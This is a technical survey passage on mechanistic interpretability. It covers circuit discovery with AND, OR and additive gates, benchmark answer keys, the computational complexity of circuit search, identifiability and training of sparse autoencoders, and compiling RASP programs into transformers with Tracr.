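Researchers usually compare a clean run on an ordinary prompt with a corrupted run on a slightly altered one. Suppose both of a gate's inputs are active in the clean run and neither is active in the corrupted run. Corrupting one input in the clean run, called noising, moves the gate from the top row of the table to the middle row. The AND output falls from 1 to 0 and the additive output from 2 to 1, so testing each input in turn reveals both. The OR output stays at 1 because the other input is still active, so neither input appears to matter.

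Denoising, which restores one input in the corrupted run, moves the gate from the bottom row to the middle row. The OR and additive outputs rise from 0 to 1, while the AND output stays at 0. Denoising therefore reveals both inputs of the OR and additive gates but neither input of the AND gate.

Using both corruption and restoration therefore recovers all three gates, and comparing the results tells them apart. Inputs found only by corruption belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to additive gates. The two lists of connections need to be about equally long. If one is much longer, it will include additive connections that narrowly missed the other list, and these will look like AND or OR connections.

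Most discovery methods only corrupt clean runs, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain how each type then fails at an OR gate. ACDC leaves a connection corrupted after classifying it as unimportant. It discards the first OR input it tests, which makes the other essential, so the testing order determines which one survives. Methods that learn a mask over all the connections at once also keep one input, because the circuit needs one and the size penalty discourages a second, and the mask's starting values determine which one they keep. Attribution patching estimates each connection's effect from a gradient (the slope of the output at its normal operating point) and finds neither input.

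They confirmed this in a tiny planted transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. A final unit receives the sum $x$ of the heads' outputs and computes one of

$$\text{AND: } \max(0, x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\max(0, 1-x).$$

When both heads are active, $x$ is 2. The OR function is flat there, so its gradient is zero, and attribution patching estimates an effect of zero for each head.

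In GPT-2, the connections classified this way behaved much as the table predicts. At one AND gate, the effect on the output distribution was 0.50 with both connections intact and at most 0.04 with either one alone. At an OR gate, it was 0.28 with both and 0.27 with either one. At an additive gate, it was 0.65 with both and 0.32 or 0.36 with one. Some of this agreement was expected, because the classification already depended on similar interventions. The gates also fit earlier work on the same task. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as backups would have, and AND gates joined components with different functions.

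A small faithful circuit is often not unique because of these gates. The smallest circuit that fully preserves the output contains every AND input, every additive input and any one input of each OR gate. A mechanism with ten two-input OR gates therefore has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally small, equally faithful circuits. Similarly, to disable the behaviour by removing as few connections as possible, the researcher must remove every OR input, every additive input and any one input of each AND gate.

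The combined method works only for these three gates. An XOR gate outputs 0 with both inputs active, 1 with one and 0 with neither. Both interventions change its output, so the method would label it additive, and only a comparison with the top row of the table would reveal the mistake. The method misses some gates completely, such as a gate with three inputs that outputs 1 when at least two are active. Corrupting one input of a clean run leaves two active, and restoring one in a corrupted run leaves two inactive, so neither experiment changes the output. The researcher has to change two inputs at once to see an effect. Testing every combination of inputs would identify any gate, but a gate with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ combinations.

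A method that changes one connection at a time is therefore certain to find the planted circuit only if the test prompts activate all the relevant inputs, the gates are of a kind that the intervention exposes, and the effects exceed the method's threshold.

### The answer key as a set of circuits

A benchmark that accepts only the circuit its builder specified will mark some correct answers wrong. Chen, Jin and colleagues make this criticism of InterpBench and of tests that use Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. A benchmark can fix this by using a set of circuits as its answer key and giving full credit for any of them.

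The tester must first choose which parts of the network a circuit may include, which inputs to use, how to ablate and how closely the outputs must match, and all of these choices affect the answer. In Yavuz's study, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Replacing them with their values from questions about other capitals (resample ablation) had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. So the neurons belong in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

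A circuit's accuracy can also depend heavily on which connections a study keeps. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, while others keep only those the method selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The way circuits are compared can also mislead. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million weights to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule broke the ties the same way in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.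 Groups of connections overlapped little under any rule, sometimes hardly more than random groups.

Once these choices are fixed, the key depends on what the tester asks for. If the method has to find a sufficient circuit, the key contains every circuit that passes the test. In a mechanism made of the three gates, each of these circuits includes all the inputs of the AND and additive gates and at least one input of each OR gate. If circuits of several sizes are acceptable, the tester can limit the number of unnecessary connections or score them separately.

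A connection matters if changing it changes the output under at least one setting of the other connections. Each connection either meets this definition or doesn't, so there is only one complete set of connections that matter. This set includes both inputs of an OR gate, since each affects the output when the other is inactive, and all three inputs of the two-out-of-three gate. In a trained network almost every connection has some slight effect, so the tester needs to set a minimum effect size, and a few connections near that threshold will remain debatable.

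Producing correct outputs is not enough for a circuit to belong in the key, as the three-connection circuit in GPT-2 illustrates. The circuit should also respond to interchange interventions as the planted program would. In the earlier example of adding three numbers, a circuit that adds correctly but does not respond to a changed partial sum computes the answer another way, so it doesn't belong in the key.

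On a very small model, the tester can apply these conditions to every possible circuit. On a larger one, the builder can use the construction to list every route by which the network carries each variable, and require a circuit to contain at least one complete route per variable. The builder could also plant a mechanism without redundancy, so that only one circuit is correct. But the test would then not measure how a method handles OR gates, which appear to be common in language models.

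### How hard the search can be

Even a complete answer key doesn't make the circuit easy to find. The previous section described computational limits for typical random graphs, while *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard circuit search is in the worst case. It treats a multi-layer perceptron as a set of neurons and a circuit as a subset of them. It sets the neurons outside the circuit to zero, except in questions that involve patching in other values.

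| Question about a given network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do at most $u$ neurons suffice to reproduce the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Do at most $u$ neurons suffice on every possible input? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can ablating at most $u$ neurons change the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Can patching at most $k$ neurons with values from input $y$ produce $y$'s output on every input in a list? | NP-complete |
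| Do at most $k$ neurons include one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits of limited size are there for one given input? | #P-complete |
| Which circuit suffices on one given input and contains at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial time |

Proposed answers to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a single input, checking a circuit means running it once. The version for all inputs is probably harder, because checking even one proposed circuit may require searching through a huge number of inputs. $\Sigma_2^p$ is the class of problems where checking an answer can require this kind of search. The difference helps explain why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and fail on other inputs.

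Counting the correct circuits of a given size is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, so there is probably no fast general way to do it. To write an answer key, builders have to rely on their knowledge of the construction or keep the model small.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that several of these problems are also hard to solve approximately. This holds for every kind of approximation they considered, including algorithms that guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size and algorithms that are usually but not always correct. Limiting the network to a few layers does not remove the difficulty.

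The last question in the table is easy because a quasi-minimal circuit is only required to work and to contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. If we ablate the neurons one at a time in a fixed order, we start with the whole network, which reproduces the output, and end with the empty circuit, which normally does not. At some point, then, removing one more neuron must break a working circuit. A binary search finds such a point by testing the circuit with half the neurons removed, then repeating the process in whichever half of the order must contain a change from working to broken. For 1,024 neurons this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of useless neurons.

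Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC is well suited to this kind of problem. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find the smallest sufficient circuit in general, but it can find circuits with some of the same useful properties.

These results describe the worst case, so the problem may still be solvable on particular networks. Trained networks may have structure that helps, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. The single-input version can also be translated into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and existing programs can solve many large practical cases of it. A planted model may be easier still, since its builder chooses how large and how redundant the mechanism is.

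### Circuits with formal guarantees

A proof can establish that a circuit works on untested inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used neural network verification software, which proves that a network's outputs stay within given bounds for every input in a region. To check a circuit, they joined it to the full network and used the software to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

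Their input guarantee covers every input in a small region around each example, such as all images whose pixels differ only slightly from a given photograph. The components outside the circuit are held at fixed values, such as zero. Their patching guarantee keeps the circuit's input at one of the examples and lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs from a region, so it covers infinitely many resample ablations at once.

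Hadad and colleagues tested the approach on small image classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and the position of a taxiing aircraft. The average circuit contained 5 to 66 neurons or image filters, depending on the task and the guarantee. Searches that checked only sampled inputs took less than a second, but their circuits met the input guarantee in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits from the verified search always met it and were only slightly larger. Finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, and up to 90 minutes for the patching guarantee. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

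They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", with a toy network of six components. Given two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$, the components hold

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for XOR. The network outputs the XOR of all six. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the output is simply $x_2$. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 compute $x_2$ correctly on every input.

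| Type of minimality | Requirement | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it works | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit in the network with fewer components works | 1 |

A greedy search that removes one component at a time can discard $v_6$, but removing any other component changes the output. The search therefore stops with five components, even though $v_1$ alone would be enough. To get further, it would have to remove a cancelling pair, such as $v_2$ and $v_3$, together.

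Greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity. They prove that it holds when a circuit must meet both guarantees together, the patching region includes the input region, and every mixture of possible activations also counts as possible. A subset-minimal circuit may still not be the smallest. To find the smallest, they look for blocking sets, groups of components from which every working circuit needs at least one member. A working circuit must therefore have at least as many components as the smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set. In some experiments the greedy circuit was exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

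None of these guarantees ensures that the circuit is the planted one. Suppose the builder of the toy network had meant it to compute $x_2$ from $v_2$ and $v_4$, which works because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and the other components had appeared during training. The cardinally minimal circuit, $v_1$, gives the right output on every input but includes neither planted component. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ is subset-minimal, but so are three other pairs, and the guarantee does not single out the builder's choice. The components that matter in the complete network are $v_1$ to $v_5$, because changing any of them changes the output. A tester who checked the network first would discover that the builder's plan was only part of the mechanism, and would correct the answer key before scoring any method against it.

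## When learned features can match planted features

A sparse autoencoder can miss the planted feature directions because other directions fit the activations equally well, because the planted directions score worse on the training objective, or because training fails to reach the best solution. Much of the mathematics for telling these cases apart comes from dictionary learning, which predates sparse autoencoders.

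The usual model is

$$x = Dz,$$

where $x$ is an activation vector of $n$ numbers. The dictionary $D$ has $m$ columns, each a feature direction of length 1, and the code $z$ lists the strengths of the $m$ features. Only $k$ of the strengths are non-zero. In superposition, $m$ is larger than $n$.

One question about this model is whether $x$ determines $z$ when $D$ is known. Finding $z$ in this case is called decoding. A separate question is whether a large collection of activation vectors determines $D$ when the codes are unknown. The order of the columns is arbitrary, and doubling a direction's length while halving its strengths leaves the activations unchanged, so we can recover at most a set of directions.

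### Whether an activation determines its code

Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active features, produce the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. This is impossible if every set of $2k$ columns of $D$ is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. At most $n$ directions can be independent in $n$ dimensions, so this condition requires $2k \le n$. Random directions achieve this limit. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, note that $2k+1$ random measurements are enough to determine a code with $k$ active features, regardless of the total number of features.

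Beyond the limit, an activation may have more than one code. The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 0, 0 give the same activation as strengths of 0, −1, −1. This particular ambiguity disappears if strengths can't be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders. Every point in the plane then has exactly one code with at most two active features, which uses the directions on either side of it.

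As with the planted clique, a unique answer can still be hard to find. With 3,200 features and 20 active, an exhaustive search would have to consider about $5 \times 10^{51}$ sets of features. Fast decoding needs the directions to be further from overlapping, and there are two standard ways to measure this. Coherence is the largest overlap between any two directions,

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i^\top d_j|.$$

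*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) quotes a classical guarantee for blocks of directions. For single directions it becomes

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1\mu\right).$$

When this holds, a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the code exactly. It picks the direction that best matches $x$, refits the strengths, and repeats this on what remains.

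The guarantee is very conservative because a single pair of similar directions can greatly weaken it. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest pair typically has an overlap of about 0.49. This gives a bound of about 1.5, so the guarantee holds only when one feature is active.

The restricted isometry property considers groups of directions instead of pairs. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

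for every $z$ with at most a given number of active features. A small $\delta$ means that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. If the property holds for $2k$ active features with $\delta$ below 1, no two codes with $k$ active features can give the same activation, because their difference would have to shrink to zero.

A small reconstruction error can accompany a large error in the code. If two feature directions have an overlap of 0.9, exchanging one feature for the other changes the code by a distance of 1.41 but the activation by only 0.45. An autoencoder with a reconstruction error of 0.45 could therefore have the wrong feature active.

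### How many active features a decoder can handle

A standard fast method, convex decoding, chooses the code with the smallest total strength among those that reproduce the activation exactly:

$$\min_z \lVert z \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dz = x.$$

In the example with three directions in a plane, the code (1, 0, 0) has a total absolute strength of 1 and the code (0, −1, −1) has a total of 2, so the method returns the first, which is sparser. The problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

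Donoho and Tanner calculated how many random measurements this method needs. If $m$ is much larger than $k$ and both are large, it almost always recovers a typical code when

$$n \ge 2k \ln(m/n), \qquad \text{or} \qquad k \le \frac{n}{2\ln(m/n)}.$$

Two synthetic benchmarks fall on opposite sides of this threshold. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Since $\ln 32$ is about 3.47, the formula gives a threshold of $100/6.93$, or about 14 active features, so this benchmark is above it. SynthSAEBench, a larger benchmark, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions with about 34 active, which is below the threshold of about 125 that the formula gives for random directions.

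| | 100 dimensions, 3,200 features | 768 dimensions, 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features in the benchmark | 20 | 34 |
| Most that coherence guarantees for random directions | 1 | 2 |
| Most that convex decoding usually handles | about 14 | about 125 |
| Most for which the code is unique in principle | 50 | 384 |

In the smaller benchmark, the activation therefore normally determines the code, but convex decoding usually fails to find it. The formula describes typical codes in very large problems, so 14 is only a guide. Donoho and Tanner's stricter formula, for success on every possible code, allows only about 6 active features, and they show that even this is too generous at practical sizes. Non-negative strengths help when $m$ is only a few times $n$, but the advantage disappears as $m/n$ grows.

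This is a guide to decoding with a known dictionary, but it doesn't limit how well a method can learn the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues found that one type of autoencoder learned almost all the planted directions when every feature was equally common. Learning combines evidence from many activations, so errors in individual codes can partly cancel. Also, about one activation in ten in this benchmark has 14 or fewer active features.

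A sparse autoencoder's encoder calculates all the strengths in one step instead of solving the convex problem, usually by multiplying the activation by a matrix and setting small or negative values to zero. The difference in quality between its codes and the best sparse codes is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual encoder is not flexible enough to close the gap, even when the activation determines the code.

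For a rough estimate of the problem's size, suppose the encoder uses the true directions and measures each feature's strength as $d_i^\top x$. In the smaller benchmark, 20 features of strength 1 add interference to every reading, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20}/\sqrt{100} = 0.45$. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will then have readings above 1, the average for an active feature, so a threshold can't separate the two groups. In the larger benchmark, the standard deviation is about 0.21, and fewer than one activation in 50 has an inactive feature with a reading above 1.

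### What the data determine

The classical result on learning $D$ assumes as many features as dimensions. The dictionary is then a square, invertible matrix, which avoids the decoding problem because knowing $D$ is enough to calculate $z = D^{-1}x$. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, asked whether noiseless activations determine such a dictionary if the codes are random and sparse.

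Placing the activations side by side gives a matrix $Y = DZ$, where each row of $Z$ contains one feature's strengths across all the samples. The rows of $Y$ are mixtures of the rows of $Z$, and because $D$ is invertible, each row of $Z$ is also some combination of the rows of $Y$. Sparsity identifies the right combinations. If two independent features are each active in 10% of samples, any mixture of both is non-zero in about 19%, so the sparsest combinations are the features themselves.

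This argument works with on the order of $n \log n$ samples. No method could do much better when features are rare, because each feature has to appear at least once. With 100 features, each active in 1% of samples, a researcher needs about 460 samples to see them all. An earlier argument required several samples of every possible set of active features, which would take about 450 million samples for 100 features with 5 active at a time.

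Spielman and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm. Searching directly for the sparsest combination is difficult, so the algorithm minimises the sum of absolute values, as convex decoding does. They proved that it recovers the whole dictionary from about $n^2 \log^2 n$ samples if at most about $\sqrt{n}$ features are active at once. Algorithms of this style fail when more than about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ features are active, although the data still determine the dictionary when a small constant fraction of all features is active. The proof of failure doesn't rule out better algorithms of other kinds.

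Superposition makes dictionary learning harder but not necessarily ambiguous. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that if every $2k$ columns of the dictionary are linearly independent, which is the condition for unique codes, then enough suitable samples also make the dictionary unique. The theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples for $m$ features with $k$ active, which is about $5 \times 10^{104}$ for 3,200 features with 20 active. It therefore shows that a unique answer exists, but not how much data a real method needs.

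Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved a result for sparse autoencoders, where the researcher doesn't know the number of features. They allow a third ambiguity besides order and scale. An alternative dictionary may split a feature into several directions, as long as some positive combination of them points almost the same way as the original.

Their identifiability theorem assumes that every activation contains at most a fixed number of features, that a feature is reasonably strong on average when it appears, and that different directions are nearly perpendicular. It also assumes that, among the samples that contain one feature, the share that contain any other given feature is far below $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ features, or about 6% for 256 features. Under these conditions, the data have a smallest dictionary, and every other dictionary that meets the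 same conditions either nearly matches it or splits its features. The proof isolates each feature with a weighted combination of samples in which the other features nearly cancel.

Independent features in a synthetic dataset can easily meet the co-occurrence condition. In the smaller benchmark just described, with equally common features, the share of samples with one feature that also contain a particular second feature is 0.6%, below the 1.8% threshold. Related concepts in language are unlikely to meet the condition. If a model has one feature for animals and another for dogs, every sample with the dog feature also contains the animal feature, so the share is 100%.

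### What the training objective rewards

Even if the data determine the planted dictionary, the autoencoder's training objective may have its minimum at a different dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum for a simple autoencoder whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder. This autoencoder has no bias and no sparsity penalty, so training only minimises reconstruction error.

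When the planted directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, one optimal autoencoder has exactly the planted directions. Its codes can still be wrong, however, and Cui and colleagues count recovery as complete only if the codes match too. In the 120-degree example, they give the features strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the three latents have strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0.

An information limit makes some of this loss unavoidable, because the example has three active features in two dimensions. Subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so no decoder could recover the original values. The one-step encoder also has an amortisation gap, because it misses the sparsest non-negative code (0.4, 0.2, 0).

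Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never contains more than one feature. The optimum is also unique if the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as features. Both results require every pair of planted directions to have an overlap of zero or less. At most $2n$ directions can satisfy this in $n$ dimensions, so in 100 dimensions the theorems cover no more than 200 features. The paper gives examples where full recovery fails on less sparse data, but doesn't prove that it always fails there.

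Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to differ. They approximate the loss by considering each feature on its own:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} M_i \,\lVert d_i - V\sigma(W d_i) \rVert^2.$$

Here $W$ is the encoder, $V$ is the decoder, and $\sigma$ sets some latents to zero. The weight $M_i$ depends on how often feature $i$ appears alone and how strong it is. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the approximation differs from the true loss by at most $(mp)^2 C$, where $C$ is the largest possible squared reconstruction error. If an average of one feature is active per ten samples, the difference is at most 1% of $C$. If the average is one per sample, the difference could be as large as $C$ itself, so the theory applies mainly to very sparse data.

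This approximate loss can be zero even if the autoencoder has found none of the planted directions. Consider two perpendicular features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an autoencoder with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = W^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It reconstructs every non-negative combination of the two features perfectly. But both latents are active whenever either feature is, and each decoder direction is about 27 degrees from the nearest planted direction. Tang and colleagues show a similar case with four planted features, where the loss is close to zero but the learned directions match none of them.

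A sparsity penalty would rule out this solution. If the decoder directions have length 1, the wrong autoencoder needs a total latent strength of about 2.24 to represent one feature, while the planted dictionary needs 1. But the penalty introduces other errors. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under the usual reconstruction loss and penalty, without assuming how the data arose. The derivation lets the codes take any non-negative values, so the results don't depend on an encoder's limitations. These conditions imply that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when some other feature is.

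A planted dog feature that always accompanies an animal feature breaks this condition. Suppose the animal direction $a$ and the dog direction $d$ are perpendicular, and both features have strength 1. Text about a cat gives the activation $a$, and text about a dog gives $a + d$. Both of the following dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| Dictionary | Total strength for a cat | Total strength for a dog |
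|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $d$ (planted) | 1 | 2 |
| $a$ and $(a+d)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has the lower penalty. It has no separate direction for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, and its latent for $a$ is inactive on dogs, so someone inspecting that latent would find a feature for "animals except dogs". Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. More training data or a better optimiser wouldn't prevent it, because the planted dictionary doesn't minimise the training objective. Scoring such an autoencoder against the planted directions therefore tests whether the objective suits hierarchical features.

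The same arithmetic affects wide dictionaries. Two unrelated features that sometimes appear together add less to the training loss if the dictionary has an extra direction for the pair. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, the optimal dictionary assigns one latent to each separate direction in the data. An autoencoder with more latents than there are planted features may therefore return extra directions even when training finds the optimal dictionary.

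### What training finds

Training adjusts the weights in small steps and can stop before reaching the minimum. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, where only the most active latent can contribute. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The second is dead, meaning it is never active.

The squared error for each feature is ½, while the planted solution has no error. But the first latent can't do better alone, because a single decoder direction cannot reconstruct two perpendicular features. The second latent receives no training signal, because it stays inactive when its weights change slightly. Restarting dead latents with new weights, a common practice, can allow training to move past this solution.

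Chen, Sheen and colleagues proved that a modified training procedure can avoid such traps. They adjust each latent's bias, the constant added to its input, to control how often the latent is active. For the proof, they simplified the procedure by fixing the bias, using random Gaussian feature directions and making the autoencoder's output so small that the latents don't influence one another. They also assumed that the conditions of their identifiability theorem hold and that all features are about equally common and often strong enough to detect. Under these assumptions, at least one latent points almost exactly along each planted direction after a constant number of training steps.

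The proof depends on having so many random latents that one of them starts close to each feature. If every activation contains $s$ equally strong features and each latent is active on a fraction $p$ of the samples, the required number of latents is roughly

$$m\,(1/p)^s.$$

For 384 features, with $s = 3$ and $p = 0.01$, the theorem gives a width of 384 million latents. In Chen, Sheen and colleagues' simulations, which let the latents interact, about three latents per feature were enough. Once one latent has learned a feature, the autoencoder reconstructs that part of the activation, so other latents would reduce the error less by learning the same feature. The theorem leaves this effect out, so it greatly overstates the necessary width.

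Other conditions in the theorem matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 features, recovery fell sharply when the co-occurrence of features approached $1/\sqrt{m}$. According to the theory, a latent should also be active somewhat, but not much, more often than the feature it is supposed to learn. A version of the method for features that differ in frequency therefore gives each group of latents its own target frequency. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), reports that in a test with 128 planted features, this version recovered all of them when the targets covered the right range and 3.9% when they did not.

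No comparable guarantee covers the ordinary autoencoder with a sparsity penalty, which can fail badly on data that should be manageable. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) planted 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with at most about 8 active on average. The decoding formula gives a limit of about 23 active directions, so a decoder given the dictionary should have had little trouble. In some versions of the data, certain features appeared only alongside others, like the dogs and animals above.

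None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, although reconstruction was almost perfect. Even in the best of ten settings, only 3.6% of the planted features had a closely matching latent of their own. The codes also had 10 to 28 times as many active latents as they should have. In one setting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active at once instead of 8. Training for twice as long hardly changed the result. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also failed, though a third of these had only 128 latents, too few to succeed.

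The learned dictionaries didn't match the theoretical optimum either. When one of two features always accompanies the other, a merged dictionary like the one for dogs and animals minimizes the objective with free codes. Plascencia found no latent that met the criterion for a merger, even when every feature belonged to such a pair. Plascencia leaves the cause open, but the theory covers two features and ideal codes, so the discrepancy could come from the encoder, the larger number of features, the finite sample or the path training took.

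If an autoencoder doesn't recover the planted features, a tester could narrow down the cause by starting it at the planted directions and training from there. If the learned directions move away and the loss falls, the objective has a better solution than the planted one. If they stay close and the loss is lower than in the ordinary runs, the ordinary runs missed a better solution.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

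Even when a dictionary has the right directions, more than one set of active features can represent the same activation. Suppose a dictionary contains $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3 = (d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular. The activation $d_1 + d_2$ can then be written exactly with the first two features active or with only the third. Two training runs could therefore learn identical directions but have different features active for the same activation.

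Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved a formal version of this observation in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They constructed a dictionary where, for any continuous encoder, another encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Researchers often check reliability by comparing the directions from two runs, but this comparison cannot detect the difference in activations.

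They also proved that two autoencoders with low reconstruction error must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, if two conditions hold. The first is the restricted isometry property, required only for combinations of features that occur in the data because checking every possible group is impractical. For the active features of any two samples taken together, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only those features. The second condition is that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths, so that no two features always appear together. The theorem does not show how to reach a low error, and it guarantees only that runs agree with each other, which they could in principle do on something other than the planted features.

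To separate the effects of the dictionary and the encoder, Nelson and colleagues planted 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time and both positive and negative strengths. They trained pairs of autoencoders that allow negative strengths and matched up their learned directions. The dictionaries were quite stable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935 between matched directions. But of the features that either encoder marked as active, only 49% were marked by both. When the researchers kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, agreement rose to 91%. The dictionaries therefore contained enough information for nearly consistent codes, but the one-step encoders did not use it.

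An encoder that refines its codes over five steps, combined with a penalty that encourages the restricted isometry property, raised agreement to 99.7%. The penalty alone had made no difference on these data, so nearly all of the improvement came from the encoder. But on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the least agreement on active features of the four versions tested, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Its agreement was 37.5%, compared with 63% for the simpler autoencoder that allows negative strengths.

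## Building a network that runs a known program

To test a method that looks for circuits or algorithms, researchers need a whole network with a known mechanism. They can compile a program into a network by calculating the weights directly from the code, or they can train a network to match the program's internal steps as well as its answers. Compiling leaves no doubt about the mechanism, but the weights look nothing like those of an ordinary trained network. Training produces more ordinary weights but makes the mechanism less certain.

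### A program in RASP

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable in a RASP program is a list with one value for each token position. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP block does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together move information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, "select" marks the positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages a variable over them.

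The standard example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that `prevs` selects | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
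| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Some trained networks can also be described by RASP programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, extracting programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. When a transformer had learned to handle longer inputs than those in its training data, they could often reduce it to a simple RASP program.

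### Compiling the program with Tracr

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that first represents the program as a graph, in which `is_x` depends on the tokens, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions. The compiler then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited. For inputs of up to three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

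Next, Tracr translates each operation separately. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP block that works as a lookup table and outputs 1 for "x" and 0 for any other token. The select and aggregate operations become one attention head. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tracr sets the score to 100 for selected positions and 0 for the rest, so an unselected position gets about $e^{-100}$ times the weight of a selected one. At the third token of "x a c x", the head gives each of the first three tokens a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and the weighted average of `is_x` is 1/3. The weights have to add up to 1 even when the program selects no position, so Tracr puts a special token at the start of every input to receive the weight in that case.

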